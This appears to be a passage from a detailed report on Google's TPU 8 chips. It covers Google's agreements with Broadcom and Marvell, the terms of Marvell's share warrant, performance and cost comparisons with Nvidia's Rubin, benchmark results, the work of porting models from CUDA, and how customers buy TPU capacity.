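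Two weeks before the TPU 8 launch, Broadcom disclosed two agreements with Google in its *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to investors dated April 6. One is a long-term agreement to develop and supply future generations of TPUs. The other covers networking and other components for Google's next AI racks "through up to 2031". News reports usually apply the 2031 date to both agreements, but in the filing it follows the one on components. The filing doesn't guarantee Broadcom all of Google's TPU work. CGTN's *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google's custom AI chips* (2026) reported that the companies did not disclose financial terms and that Broadcom's shares rose about 3% in extended trading.

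### The April talks with Marvell

On April 19, three days before Google announced TPU 8, The Information reported that Google was discussing two new chips with Marvell. It cited two people with knowledge of the talks. One chip was a TPU built for inference. The other was a memory processing unit that would work alongside TPUs. Google planned to make nearly two million of the memory units (The Decoder's *Google plans nearly two million new AI chips*), and the companies hoped to finish the design as soon as 2027 (Business Recorder's *Google in talks with Marvell to build new AI chips* (2026)). They had not yet signed a contract (The Next Web's *Google is in talks with Marvell to build custom AI inference chips* (2026)).

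Marvell had experience with inference chips. According to The Decoder, it designed the first one for Groq, the start-up whose technology Nvidia later licensed for its own inference chip.

Neither company has published a design for the memory processing unit. The Decoder reports only that the unit and the TPU would divide tasks according to how much computing and memory each task needs. In a language model, the obvious task to move to the memory unit is attention, the data-heavy step that reads the KV cache.

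In the earlier trillion-parameter example, a TPU working alone reads about 205 MB of cache in each layer for every new token of a 100,000-token conversation. If the memory unit stored the cache and did the attention calculation itself, the TPU would send it a query, the list of numbers that the calculation compares with the stored keys, and get back a result of the same size. With 64 attention heads, 128 numbers per head and two bytes per number, each list is about 16 KB. About 33 KB would cross the link between the chips, instead of 205 MB, and the TPU could use its HBM for parameters and more users.

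The round trip adds delay, since the next step of the layer can't start until the result comes back. At 2 microseconds per trip, 60 layers would add 0.12 milliseconds to each decoding step. That hardly matters in an 11-millisecond step with many users, but it is 6% of a 2-millisecond step with one. The unit also needs fast memory of its own. The whole cache for this conversation is 12.3 GB, so a unit that read 1 TB per second would take 12 milliseconds per token. Google would have to spread long conversations over several units or give each unit memory nearly as fast as HBM.

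A simpler unit would only store the caches and pass them to the TPU when needed. Designers could build it sooner, but the link between the two chips would limit its speed.

Two million units is a large order. With one for each TPU, it would be enough for about 1,700 full TPU 8i pods.

### The August disclosure

Marvell and Google signed a commercial agreement on July 29, and Marvell made it public on August 19 in Marvell's *Form 8-K* (2026). The filing describes custom chips that "attach to the TPU ecosystem" and lists five kinds:

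- AI inference accelerators
- near-memory compute, which does calculations beside the memory instead of moving the data to a distant processor
- memory interface controllers, which connect a processor to additional memory
- storage controllers, which manage drives
- network interface controllers, which connect a server to the network

Futurum points out that the inference accelerators and near-memory compute closely match the two chips in the April report. But the filing doesn't call the accelerators TPUs, and it gives no chip names, quantities or delivery dates. Most of the items on the list are supporting parts, a category Marvell calls "XPU attach", where XPU means any AI processor.

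Futurum also speculates that Marvell may work on Frozen v2, a Google project that The Information reported, citing two unnamed people. The chip would have a Gemini model's architecture built permanently into its circuits, but Google could still update the model's parameters. Engineers reportedly expect it to produce 6 to 10 times as many tokens per unit of energy as the newest TPUs and to be deployed in 2028.

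Matt Murphy, Marvell's chief executive, told investors on August 27 that the arrangement covers projects Marvell had won over the past several years, newly won designs and possible future ones (Benzinga's *Transcript* (2026)). Marvell's earlier targets already included the revenue expected through fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028. The large increase would start in fiscal 2029. This timing fits the April report, because a chip whose design is finished in 2027 would normally reach volume production in 2028.

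### How the warrant works

A warrant is a right to buy new shares from a company at a fixed price until a certain date. If the market price rises above the fixed price, the holder can buy at a discount. If it doesn't, the holder can let the warrant lapse and lose nothing. Because the company creates new shares, its other shareholders then own a smaller part of it.

Google can buy up to 58,970,907 Marvell shares at $206.58 each until August 18, 2033. Buying them all would cost Google $12.18 billion, which is not the value of the right to buy them. The shares equal 6.7% of the 876.9 million that Marvell had outstanding, or 6.3% of the total including the new shares.

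Google can use the warrant to buy only shares that have vested, meaning that the condition attached to them has been met. Marvell's *Warrant to Purchase Common Stock* (2026) sets two conditions. The first 1,360,867 shares vest with time alone, in four quarterly portions over the first year, starting on November 18, 2026. News reports disagreed about the value of these shares. At the exercise price, they come to $281 million, or 2.3% of the whole warrant.

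The other 57,610,040 shares vest in 240 tranches as Marvell earns revenue from Google. Each $500 million of revenue releases 240,042 shares, except that the last tranche is 40 shares smaller. All of them vest if that revenue reaches $120 billion between August 1, 2026 and January 29, 2033. The table shows several possible totals, including the first-year shares. The last column is Google's profit if Marvell's stock is at $300.

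| Google's purchases by January 2033 | Average per year | Shares vested, millions | Percentage of Marvell's August 2026 shares | Profit at $300 per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $1.5 billion | 6.2 | 0.7% | $0.6 billion |
| $30 billion | $4.6 billion | 15.8 | 1.8% | $1.5 billion |
| $60 billion | $9.2 billion | 30.2 | 3.4% | $2.8 billion |
| $120 billion | $18.5 billion | 59.0 | 6.7% | $5.5 billion |

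A chip counts towards the revenue only if Marvell developed it under a written order from Google and Google has the right to decide whether Marvell may sell it to anyone else. Standard Marvell parts don't count, even if Google buys them in large numbers. Purchases by third parties that Google authorises also count, which could matter as Google sells more TPUs to outside customers.

Google doesn't need $12 billion in cash to benefit. In a cashless exercise, it gives up part of its shares in place of payment:

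shares received = shares exercised × (market price − exercise price) / market price

The market price here is an average over 30 trading days. At $300, Google would receive about 74,700 shares, worth $22.4 million, from one tranche of 240,042 shares without paying anything. If Google exercised the entire warrant this way, it would receive 18.4 million shares, or about 2% of Marvell. The reported 7% stake is therefore the most that Google could own through the warrant.

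Google also can't sell the first-year shares until November 10, 2027, unless it first completes qualification of "the custom product known as Kestrel". The warrant doesn't include a description of Kestrel, but the clause shows that at least one chip was far enough along in August 2026 to have a name and an expected final production version.

### A discount that grows with Marvell's share price

The warrant works like a rebate because Google earns it by buying chips. Futurum calculates that at about $230 per share, the price after the announcement, each tranche gives Google an immediate profit of $5.6 million, or 1.1% of the $500 million it has to spend. At Marvell's June high of $329.88, the rebate would be 5.9%, so Google would get a larger discount if its orders pushed up Marvell's shares.

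The 1.1% figure understates the warrant's value because Google can wait until 2033 to decide whether to buy, and never has to buy at a loss. The standard Black-Scholes formula for pricing options accounts for this. Assuming 50% annual volatility and a 4% interest rate, it values the right to buy one share at about $135 when the stock trades at $230. A tranche that is certain to vest would then be worth about $32 million, or 6.5% of the purchases required for it to vest. Lower volatility would reduce this estimate, but it would stay well above 1.1%.

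Marvell gave Amazon a similar warrant in December 2025 for up to 1,045,171 shares, which vest as Amazon buys Marvell's optical products. Google's warrant covers 56 times as many shares. Futurum names AMD's October 2025 deal with OpenAI as the model. Under that deal, up to 160 million AMD shares vest as OpenAI deploys 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips.

### Why $120 billion is not an order

Marvell's filing describes Google's purchases as "discretionary". It discloses no minimum quantity or exclusivity, so $120 billion is only the level of purchases at which all the warrant's shares will have been released.

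Reaching the full amount would require an enormous increase in business. Marvell expects total revenue of about $12 billion in fiscal 2027 and $18 billion in fiscal 2028. On the August call, J.P. Morgan's Harlan Sur estimated Marvell's custom-chip revenue from all customers at $5 billion to $6 billion in calendar 2027. Even if all of that came from Google, Google would still have to spend more than $22 billion a year over the following five years. Murphy called the full amount "just a monster number" and described it as the result if every project reached its maximum.

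A smaller total would still be important for Marvell. The company had earlier targeted more than $10 billion in custom chip revenue for fiscal 2029, and Google could account for most of that by buying at half the maximum rate. Futurum also compares the $120 billion with Marvell's list of more than 50 potential projects, worth about $75 billion over their lifetimes. Adding the two figures could count some projects twice, because the warrant covers existing and possible projects that may already be on the list.

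### Replacing Broadcom, bargaining with it or adding capacity

Investors initially treated the deal as a gain for Marvell at Broadcom's expense. Before trading opened on August 19, Marvell's shares were up more than 11% and Broadcom's were down more than 3% (BNN Bloomberg's *Marvell gives Google option to buy US$12.2 billion stake* (2026)). Marvell's shares ended the day up 9.8% (SiliconANGLE's *Marvell shares jump 9.8% on Google chip design deal* (2026)). At about $230 a share, that gain added roughly $18 billion to Marvell's market value, more than Google would pay to exercise the entire warrant.

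The agreements give little sign that Marvell is replacing Broadcom. Google had committed to Broadcom for future TPU generations less than four months earlier, and most of the parts on Marvell's list work alongside a TPU. The two companies could compete over inference accelerators and over network parts, which Broadcom's component agreement also covers. A larger change would probably have to wait for a new TPU generation, since moving a half-finished chip to another partner means repeating much of the physical design.

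Bargaining power is a more convincing motive. Futurum, an advisory firm that works for technology companies, argues that Google gains a second source and more power over Broadcom's prices. If a hypothetical chip costs a partner $5,000 to make and the partner earns a 60% gross margin, Google pays $12,500. At a 45% margin, Google pays about $9,100, or 27% less. That saving is far more than the warrant is likely to return on each purchase. Marvell accepts lower margins on custom chips than on its standard products, and it told investors in August that growth in its custom business would reduce its overall margin. But MediaTek already gave Google an alternative to Broadcom, so bargaining power alone doesn't explain an agreement covering five kinds of chip.

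The argument that Marvell adds capacity depends on which kind of capacity is scarce. Marvell can contribute engineers, finished designs for memory and storage controllers, and the production it has reserved, but it can't increase TSMC's total output or the world's supply of HBM. It planned to prepay suppliers about $1 billion during fiscal 2027 to secure capacity. Futurum argues that Broadcom's designers are busy with the TPUs themselves, which would leave the supporting chips to another company.

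The best explanation for most of the deal is that Google wants more kinds of chips around the TPU than its existing partners were building, and Marvell already sold similar products. The deal also strengthens Google's bargaining power at little cost, since Google has promised no purchases and can give the next version of any chip to another company. The warrant gives Google a reason to stay with Marvell, but a reward of a few percent wouldn't outweigh a much better price elsewhere.

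## How TPU 8 compares with Nvidia's chips

TPU 8's main competitor is Nvidia's Rubin GPU, sold in racks of 72 called the Vera Rubin NVL72. A single Rubin is two to three times as fast as a TPU 8 chip on most measures, but Google connects far more chips by fast direct links. Google hasn't published prices for TPU 8, and none of the main public benchmarks had included it by mid-November 2026, so it's still unknown which of the two does a given job more cheaply.

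### One Rubin against one TPU

Nvidia lists Rubin at 35 petaFLOPS in FP4 for dense matrices on its specification page, about 2.8 times TPU 8t's dense 12.6 petaFLOPS. News reports usually credit Rubin with 50 petaFLOPS and 22 TB per second of memory bandwidth, as Tom's Hardware did when Nvidia launched it in January 2026. The 50 petaFLOPS would be four times TPU 8t's figure, but the two aren't comparable because Nvidia marks the 50 as a sparse figure, which applies only when the chip can skip zeros in the data.

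The page now also lists memory bandwidth of 19.2 TB per second. SemiAnalysis had expected a shortfall because memory makers were struggling to reach the speeds Nvidia had asked for, which were well above the HBM4 standard.

| | Rubin | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak petaFLOPS in FP4, dense | 35 | 12.6 | 10.1 |
| HBM capacity | 288 GB | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 19.2 TB/s | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s |
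| Peak operations per byte of HBM traffic | 1,823 | 1,930 | 1,174 |
| Direct links per chip, both directions | 3 TB/s | 2.4 TB/s | 2.4 TB/s |

Rubin is therefore 2.8 times as fast as TPU 8t in FP4, but the gap depends on the number format. Rubin's BF16 speed is 4 petaFLOPS, about a ninth of its FP4 speed. If TPU 8t runs BF16 at a quarter of its FP4 speed, it reaches 3.15 petaFLOPS, and Rubin is only about 1.3 times as fast. A developer who trains mostly in 16-bit formats would then see much less difference between the chips than in FP4.

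For decoding, memory bandwidth matters more. Rubin reads its full 288 GB in 15 milliseconds, while TPU 8i takes 33. Rubin's ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth is close to TPU 8t's, so more of its matrix circuits sit idle during decoding than TPU 8i's do. It still reads parameters and caches 2.2 times as fast as TPU 8i.

These comparisons also depend on what counts as one chip. Nvidia's Rubin package contains two large dies with a total of 336 billion transistors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. TPU 8i Max, which combines two TPU 8i chips in one package, should reach 58% of Rubin's dense FP4 speed and 90% of its memory bandwidth.

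### One rack against one pod

In an NVL72 rack, every GPU connects to switch chips through NVLink, Nvidia's counterpart to ICI. The table compares the largest group of chips that each company connects using its own direct links.

| | NVL72 | TPU 8i pod, active chips | TPU 8t superpod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 1,024 | 9,600 |
| Peak exaFLOPS in FP4, dense | 2.5 | 10.3 | 121 |
| HBM capacity | 20.7 TB | 295 TB | 2,074 TB |
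| HBM bandwidth | 1.4 PB/s | 8.8 PB/s | 62.7 PB/s |
| Layout | Switched | Boardfly | 3D torus |

The superpod has 48 times the computing speed of an NVL72 and 100 times the memory, but it fills 300 racks. The same number of NVL72 racks would hold 21,600 GPUs with 756 exaFLOPS, six times as much as the superpod, and would need three to four times the power, by the estimates below. The table therefore compares the size of the systems each company connects with its fast links, rather than how much computing fits in a building.

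The usefulness of that reach depends on the traffic. Nvidia's specification page lists 3 TB per second of NVLink bandwidth for each GPU, although a technical post from November 16 still lists 3.6. At the lower figure, a GPU can send 1.5 TB per second to the others in its rack in any pattern. A TPU 8i also has to forward other chips' messages, so it can send only about 170 GB per second when traffic is spread evenly across its pod. For a mixture-of-experts model that fits in one rack, Nvidia therefore has roughly nine times the usable bandwidth per chip.

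Many models fit in the rack's memory. A trillion parameters in FP4 take up 500 GB of the 20.7 TB. At 1.2 GB of cache per user, as in the earlier example, the rest could hold the caches for more than 16,000 conversations.

Beyond the rack, Nvidia's GPUs communicate over InfiniBand or Ethernet at up to 225 GB per second in each direction. That is still a third more than TPU 8i achieves when traffic is spread evenly. For a job of 1,000 chips, Boardfly avoids network cards and packet switches, which may reduce delay and cost. TPU 8t has a clearer advantage in training traffic that moves around rings, which can use up to 1.2 TB per second in each direction throughout the superpod, about five times what a Rubin GPU can send outside its rack.

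A network with fewer hops doesn't necessarily have less delay, because switches take time too. Ibarra and colleagues report that, in many of their tests, small messages between a model's experts arrived sooner over a TPU torus than through Nvidia's single layer of switches.

Nvidia has shown that training can scale efficiently across racks. Nvidia (2026) reports that 1,024 Rubin GPUs trained DeepSeek-V3 to the required accuracy in 4.14 minutes in MLPerf Training v6.1. Going from 256 to 1,024 GPUs gave more than 97% of the ideal speedup. But 256 GPUs already need four racks, so this result doesn't measure how much efficiency is lost when training first expands beyond one rack.

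### What a TPU would have to cost

Google gives TPU 8's performance per dollar only relative to Ironwood. Nvidia compares Vera Rubin with its own older GB200 system, claiming that Vera Rubin runs the model Kimi K2 Thinking at a tenth of the cost per million tokens. The two claims have different baselines, models and speed targets, so combining them wouldn't show which company is cheaper. Nvidia's product page gives no price, and Google Cloud's price list includes no TPU newer than Ironwood.

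The last column uses the specifications to calculate the hourly cost, including power, below which a TPU would do the same work for less money than Rubin. This assumes that both chips reach the same share of their limits.

| Job | What limits it | Rubin's speed relative to the TPU | Break-even cost of the TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in FP4 on TPU 8t | Arithmetic | 2.8 times | 36% of Rubin's |
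| Training in BF16 on TPU 8t, at the assumed speed | Arithmetic | 1.3 times | 79% of Rubin's |
| Decoding on TPU 8i | HBM bandwidth | 2.2 times | 45% of Rubin's |

A TPU that used more of its peak speed than an Nvidia chip could cost more and still do more computation per dollar. Google's own data centres also have a cost advantage, because Google pays its design partners' margins but not Nvidia's.

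### Performance per watt

Nvidia gives more information about power than Google. Its specification page lists 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, including each GPU's share of the other equipment. That may be optimistic, because Tom's Hardware relayed an unconfirmed report that one GPU alone can draw 2.3 kilowatts, which would leave little for processors, switches and cooling. In a recent benchmark entry, 32 Rubin GPUs had an operating power of 100.89 kilowatts, or 3.15 kilowatts each.

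For TPU 8, the table uses the earlier power estimates, which are based on Google's efficiency claims. These estimates are 1.4 to 1.8 kilowatts with overheads for TPU 8t and 1.1 to 1.5 kilowatts for TPU 8i.

| 100 megawatts of | Chips | Peak exaFLOPS in FP4 | HBM bandwidth, PB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, by Nvidia's specification | 40,000 | 1,400 | 770 |
| Rubin, at the power in the benchmark entry | 31,700 | 1,110 | 610 |
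| TPU 8t (estimate) | 56,000–71,000 | 700–900 | 360–470 |
| TPU 8i (estimate) | 69,000–88,000 | 700–890 | 590–760 |

By these figures, Rubin does 1.2 to 2 times as much FP4 arithmetic per watt as TPU 8t, while TPU 8i has about the same memory bandwidth per watt as Rubin. The figures in the TPU rows could be far from correct, because they depend on the assumption that Google based its claims on peak speed.

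### The benchmarks of 2026

MLPerf is the best-known set of AI hardware benchmarks. MLCommons, an industry consortium, sets the rules and publishes the results, but each company decides which systems to enter and which tests to run.

| Benchmark | Results published | TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| MLPerf Inference v6.0 | Early 2026 | None |
| MLPerf Training v6.0 | June | None on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS 20B or Llama 3.1 405B |
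| MLPerf Inference v6.1 | September | None reported |
| InferenceX | September and November | Ironwood |
| MLPerf Training v6.1 | November | Ironwood |

Google last entered a TPU, Trillium, in MLPerf Inference in April 2025, according to Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. For the September round, HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) lists only Nvidia, AMD and Intel as participants. TPU 8 was not yet available to ordinary customers then, but Ironwood was, so Ironwood's absence was Google's choice.

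Even when rivals take part, the results can be hard to compare. The Decoder noted that Nvidia entered systems of up to 288 GPUs in the v6.0 inference round, while AMD compared machines with eight. In a table from the June training round, Wccftech lists 0.40 minutes for Nvidia on one Llama test and 8.27 minutes for the nearest alternative. Readers can't calculate speed per chip from that twentyfold difference without knowing how many chips each system used.

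### What the Ironwood tests show

SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark is the closest to a direct test of TPUs against Nvidia's GPUs. It serves a model to a growing number of users, records the speed each user gets and the total throughput, and divides the throughput by an estimated hourly cost. The September tests by Ibarra and colleagues, which used Qwen3.5 in FP8, also covered Nvidia's B200 and B300 GPUs from the previous generation, Blackwell.

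| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per chip, at 20 per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Average wait for the first token in that test | 5.4 s | 3.75 s | 2.4 s |
| Cost per million tokens, at 100 per second per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |

Ironwood was only about 5% faster than either GPU in the high-volume test, and slower than both over most of the range. Its advantage was its lower cost. The published ratios imply that a purchased Ironwood chip costs about $1.21 per hour, compared with $1.73 for a B200 and $2.26 for a B300. The speeds were measured, but the costs are SemiAnalysis's estimates of what it takes to own and run each chip. If Ironwood cost 23% more than estimated, its lead over the B200 at 100 tokens per second would disappear.

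The September tests used a random prompt for each request. In November, Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, moved to agentic work, with long conversations and many calls to the model. Ironwood did well on all four models they tested:

- On GLM-5.2 in FP8, it produced 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as B200, B300 and AMD's MI355X. Nvidia's GPUs still beat it when they used FP4, with some loss of accuracy.
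- On Qwen3.5, it beat Nvidia's GB300 rack in FP8 at every speed and about matched it in FP4.
- On Kimi K3, whose parameters come in a 4-bit format, it was competitive with the GB300 rack and ahead of the smaller Nvidia systems.
- On Meta's Muse Spark Open, which Meta designed with GPUs in mind, it was competitive per dollar.

The Qwen3.5 result depended on running prefill and decoding on separate groups of chips. In September, the public TPU software couldn't yet do this well, and the GB300 rack led by about 30% in performance per dollar at medium response times. Two months of software work changed the outcome on the same hardware.

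SemiAnalysis is independent of both chip makers, but Google's engineers tuned the software for the September tests, and two companies that work with Google on that software submitted some of the November results. Nvidia also has a lot of practice at tuning for benchmarks, so the comparison isn't unfair. But because of this tuning, the results show what experts can get from a TPU, which may be more than a new customer gets.

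The Ironwood results are evidence that a slower chip can be more cost-effective and that outside developers can run open models well on TPUs. They don't test TPU 8's native FP4, Boardfly or Collectives Acceleration Engine, which Ironwood lacks, and they compare older chips from both companies. Ibarra and colleagues forecast that TPU 8i will be competitive with Rubin.

Whether Ironwood's lead over Blackwell carries over to the next generation depends on which company improved its chips more. If Rubin serves 2 to 3.7 times as many tokens as a GB300 and costs 1.5 times as much to own, it would deliver 1.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per dollar. That range includes the 1.8 times that Google claims for TPU 8i over Ironwood. The cost is hypothetical, but the example shows that Nvidia could easily take the lead.

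### Moving a model from CUDA to TPUs

Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, a software library that runs on many kinds of chip. PyTorch relies on kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on the chip, and most models' kernels use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. New models usually work on Nvidia hardware first. According to Ibarra and colleagues, release-day support for new models in vLLM and SGLang, the two main open-source programs for serving language models, is mainly for Nvidia hardware.

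Google's equivalent is JAX and the XLA compiler, together with Pallas, a language for writing TPU kernels in Python. PyTorch users have long needed a translation layer. The current version, TorchAX, intercepts each PyTorch operation and converts it to JAX. This has caused enough problems that Google is replacing it with TorchTPU, which makes the TPU an ordinary PyTorch device. Google announced the native PyTorch support as a preview in April. In early September TorchTPU was still in private beta, and Google planned to open its source code in mid-October.

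With TorchTPU, moving a model from Nvidia GPUs takes roughly these steps:

1. Change the device in the code from a GPU to a TPU, and run the model one operation at a time to find anything that fails.
2. Compile it. PyTorch records the model's operations as a graph, and XLA turns the graph into a TPU program.
3. Replace the custom CUDA kernels, which can't run on a TPU, with Pallas versions.
4. Adjust the data layout to suit the TPU's large matrix unit.
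5. Divide the model among the chips again, for a torus or Boardfly instead of a switched rack, and tune the serving software.

The first two steps can be quick, but the difficulty of the others varies a lot between models. GPUs multiply small blocks of numbers, so a model with attention heads 64 numbers wide, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, runs at close to full speed on them. On Ironwood's grid of 256 × 256 cells, the same heads can use at most a quarter of the matrix unit during attention. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a model with suitable dimensions needs weeks of tuning, while one that fits badly needs new kernels just to reach parity.

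Data layout also affects how much memory is usable. On models with one key-value head per device, the Ironwood software filled half of each block of the KV cache with padding. Engineers doubled the usable cache by rearranging the data, without changing the model, which raised throughput by 16.5% with 128 requests in progress. A customer unfamiliar with TPUs might never have found the problem.

Some of this work will have to be redone for TPU 8i. Ironwood code should run on it, but several Ironwood speedups relied on the SparseCores, which TPU 8i lacks, so matching those speedups may take new kernels.

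Moving from TPUs to Nvidia GPUs is somewhat easier than the reverse because JAX runs on both, but developers still have to rewrite TPU kernels and rework how they divide work among chips. A few months of engineering in either direction is a small expense for a company that spends billions of dollars on chips, but it can cost a small team that relies on ready-made CUDA software more than the team saves on hardware.

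### Nvidia's response

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast, about six months before the November tests, that no other chip makers were using InferenceX to show what their hardware could do. Google has since done so for Ironwood. Shan and colleagues write that Nvidia then had a team work nights and weekends on a better GB300 result for Qwen3.5. In the first result Nvidia submitted, the GB300 in FP4 still cost 1.64 times as much per token as Ironwood in FP8 over most of the range.

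*NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) presents Vera Rubin, Nvidia's broader competitor to TPU 8, as the leader in both training and agentic inference. Nvidia had the fastest time on all seven tests in MLPerf Training v6.1 and was the only company with results on all of them. Per GPU, Rubin was 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the GB300.

Those results fall somewhat short of Nvidia's marketing. Nvidia projects on its product page that Vera Rubin will need a quarter as many GPUs as GB200 to train a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters. On Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* page, the GB300 is up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200. Multiplying the best cases makes Vera Rubin 3.2 times as fast as the GB200, so it would need about a third as many GPUs for the same job. Larger models may gain more, but no published test uses a model with 10 trillion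 parameters.

The inference claims vary much more. Nvidia reports up to 3.7 times the GB300's throughput in MLPerf Inference v6.1, and more than 10 times its throughput per watt on Kimi K3 in a new benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints. The Kimi K3 figure comes from these two runs, both with users getting at least 50 tokens per second:

| | Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
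| Tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Operating power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens per second per kW | 410 | 37 |

The ratio is 11, but it depends heavily on the speed target, as does Google's 80% gain for TPU 8i. To meet the target, the GB300 system could handle only one request per GPU, while Rubin handled 32. The Rubin result was also provisional because MLCommons had not yet verified it.

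Nvidia has also begun to specialise. In December 2025 it licensed Groq's technology and hired the start-up's founder in a $20 billion deal, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts the Groq 3 language processing unit, a dedicated inference chip* (2026). CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026) notes that the licence is non-exclusive. The first product, the Groq 3 LPU, appeared in March 2026, five weeks before TPU 8. Both companies were responding to growing demand for fast decoding.

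TPU 8i is closely related to TPU 8t, while Groq 3 is a different kind of processor from Rubin and has no HBM. Each Groq 3 chip has 500 MB of SRAM that it reads at 150 TB per second, according to Noqta. Its computing speed is about a twenty-fifth of a Rubin GPU's, according to HotHardware. An LPX rack of 256 chips holds 128 GB, so a trillion-parameter model in FP4 would need four racks for its parameters alone. Nvidia therefore sells LPX racks as an addition to Vera Rubin, whose GPUs supply the large memory.

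The result is very fast for a single user. Nvidia (2026) announced in August that Groq 3 LPX was in full production, with the cloud company Nebius as its first adopter. Nvidia says that in a test by Artificial Analysis, it ran the 31-billion-parameter model Gemma 4 at 3,400 tokens per second with 100,000 tokens of context. In the earlier TPU 8i example, waiting for other chips takes 0.9 milliseconds per token, which by itself would limit a user to about 1,100 tokens per second without speculative decoding. That example uses a much larger model, but the comparison suggests that Nvidia is aiming for a faster and more expensive service than Google is with TPU 8i.

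Google is also one of Nvidia's customers. Koparkar lists Google Cloud among the 20 partners that submitted Nvidia results in the November training round. Google Cloud rented out machines with Nvidia's H200 and B200 GPUs in 2025, and its Virgo Network can also connect Rubin GPUs. A cloud customer that depends on CUDA can therefore stay with Google by renting GPUs. Google may compare TPU 8 with Ironwood partly because a direct comparison with Rubin would set it against another product that Google sells.

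## Who buys TPUs and on what terms

Google has about 100 large TPU customers, but in mid-November 2026 they could order only Ironwood and older generations on ordinary terms. Until recently, customers could only rent TPUs in Google's cloud. Google now also sells complete TPU systems, which other companies run in their own data centres.

### When customers can get TPU 8

In April, Google promised that both chips would be generally available later in 2026, and King's *Google unveils a new TPU lineup*, written for Bloomberg, reported the same date. At least one analyst note expected late 2027 instead. By early August, Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU release notes*, which record each change in availability, had no entry for TPU 8, not even for a preview. In mid-November, Google Cloud still marked all four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon".

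Google announced Ironwood's general availability almost five months before it took effect. The company had introduced the chip in April 2025. On November 6, Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2025), in *Announcing Ironwood TPUs General Availability and new Axion VMs*, presented it as ready, but insideHPC's *Google Cloud Announces GA of Ironwood TPUs* (2025) noted that general availability would come "in the coming weeks". According to the release notes, a preview began on November 24 and general availability on March 31, 2026. Accounts that date Ironwood's general availability to late 2025 probably follow the November 6 post.

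Trillium was quicker than Ironwood, becoming generally available in December 2024, about seven months after its announcement in May. Trillium's timetable would put general availability of TPU 8 in late November 2026, and Ironwood's would put it in April 2027. Late 2027 would be a much longer delay than either, so general availability around the end of 2026 or in early 2027 looks more likely.

Google can use a new TPU long before its customers can. When Trillium became generally available, Google had already trained Gemini 2.0 on it and was just starting to deliver the first large batches to its biggest cloud customers. Management told investors in July 2026 that TPU supply goes first to Google's own frontier AI work, according to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript and summary of the call. Google may therefore use TPU 8 heavily before the chip appears on its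 price list, and the TPU sales it reported for 2026 probably came mostly from older chips.

### Three ways to get TPUs

| | Where the chips are | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Renting from Google Cloud | Google's data centres | Ironwood and Trillium available |
| Buying a TPU system | The customer's data centre | Google began recording revenue in 2026 |
| Renting from another provider | The provider's data centre | Oracle and Crux AI plan to start in 2027 |

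Cloud customers usually rent a slice of a pod. They can reserve one for 1 to 90 days and check availability up to 120 days ahead, or use Flex-start to get TPUs for up to seven days without a long-term reservation. Google introduced both options as previews in 2025. Since June 2026, customers have also been able to create TPU machines with the same tools they use for Google's other cloud servers, which makes TPUs slightly easier to adopt. The largest buyers negotiate multi-year contracts.

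Google Cloud's Thomas Kurian described a TPU system as hardware, system software, compilers and optical networking assembled as a unit (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). Buying one suits customers that have their own buildings and power, or that have to keep their data on site.

When Google sells a TPU system instead of renting it out, the buyer also takes on the risk that a newer chip will make it unattractive. A $1 billion hardware sale adds roughly the full amount to Google's revenue on delivery, whereas a five-year lease for the same total adds $50 million per quarter. A few big deliveries can therefore make a quarter's growth look unusually fast.

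Google can reach customers through other cloud providers without using its own data centers. On October 27, Oracle (2026) announced that it would offer TPUs through its cloud, with deployments beginning in 2027 and growing over several years. Oracle says it will be the first hyperscaler (a very large cloud company) other than Google to offer them. According to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026), the companies disclosed no capacity, prices or TPU models.

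### Crux AI, the venture with Blackstone

Crux AI is a cloud company that buys TPUs from Google and rents them out. Google and the investment firm Blackstone announced the venture in May 2026, and it launched under its present name in September. Blackstone supplied the initial $5 billion of equity, and Google has a minority stake. Crux's head, Benjamin Treynor Sloss, is a former Google executive, and its development chief, Alan Duong, used to run data-centre infrastructure at Meta (ServerNews' *Crux AI будет строить ИИ ЦОД и продавать Google TPU всем желающим* (2026)).

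Crux plans to have 500 megawatts of TPU capacity in 2027 and several gigawatts later. *Inside Blackstone's Bid to Rule Over AI Financing* (Campbell) describes the original plan as spending $5 billion on 500 megawatts of TPUs, but that sum is equity, and debt covers most of the cost. Crux has a $22 billion loan from banks including Goldman Sachs and Barclays, and in November it asked to raise the loan to as much as $29 billion, according to *Blackstone-Backed Crux AI Seeks to Raise Its Google TPU Loan* (Faisal, 2026). At $29 billion, Crux would have borrowed $5.80 for every dollar of that equity.

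The chips and Crux's customer contracts secure the loan. Chips lose value quickly, so the lenders depend mainly on the contracts. The loan is fairly safe if a customer signs for five years and pays on time. If customers leave early, the lenders are left with used TPUs, which few companies have the software skills to run.

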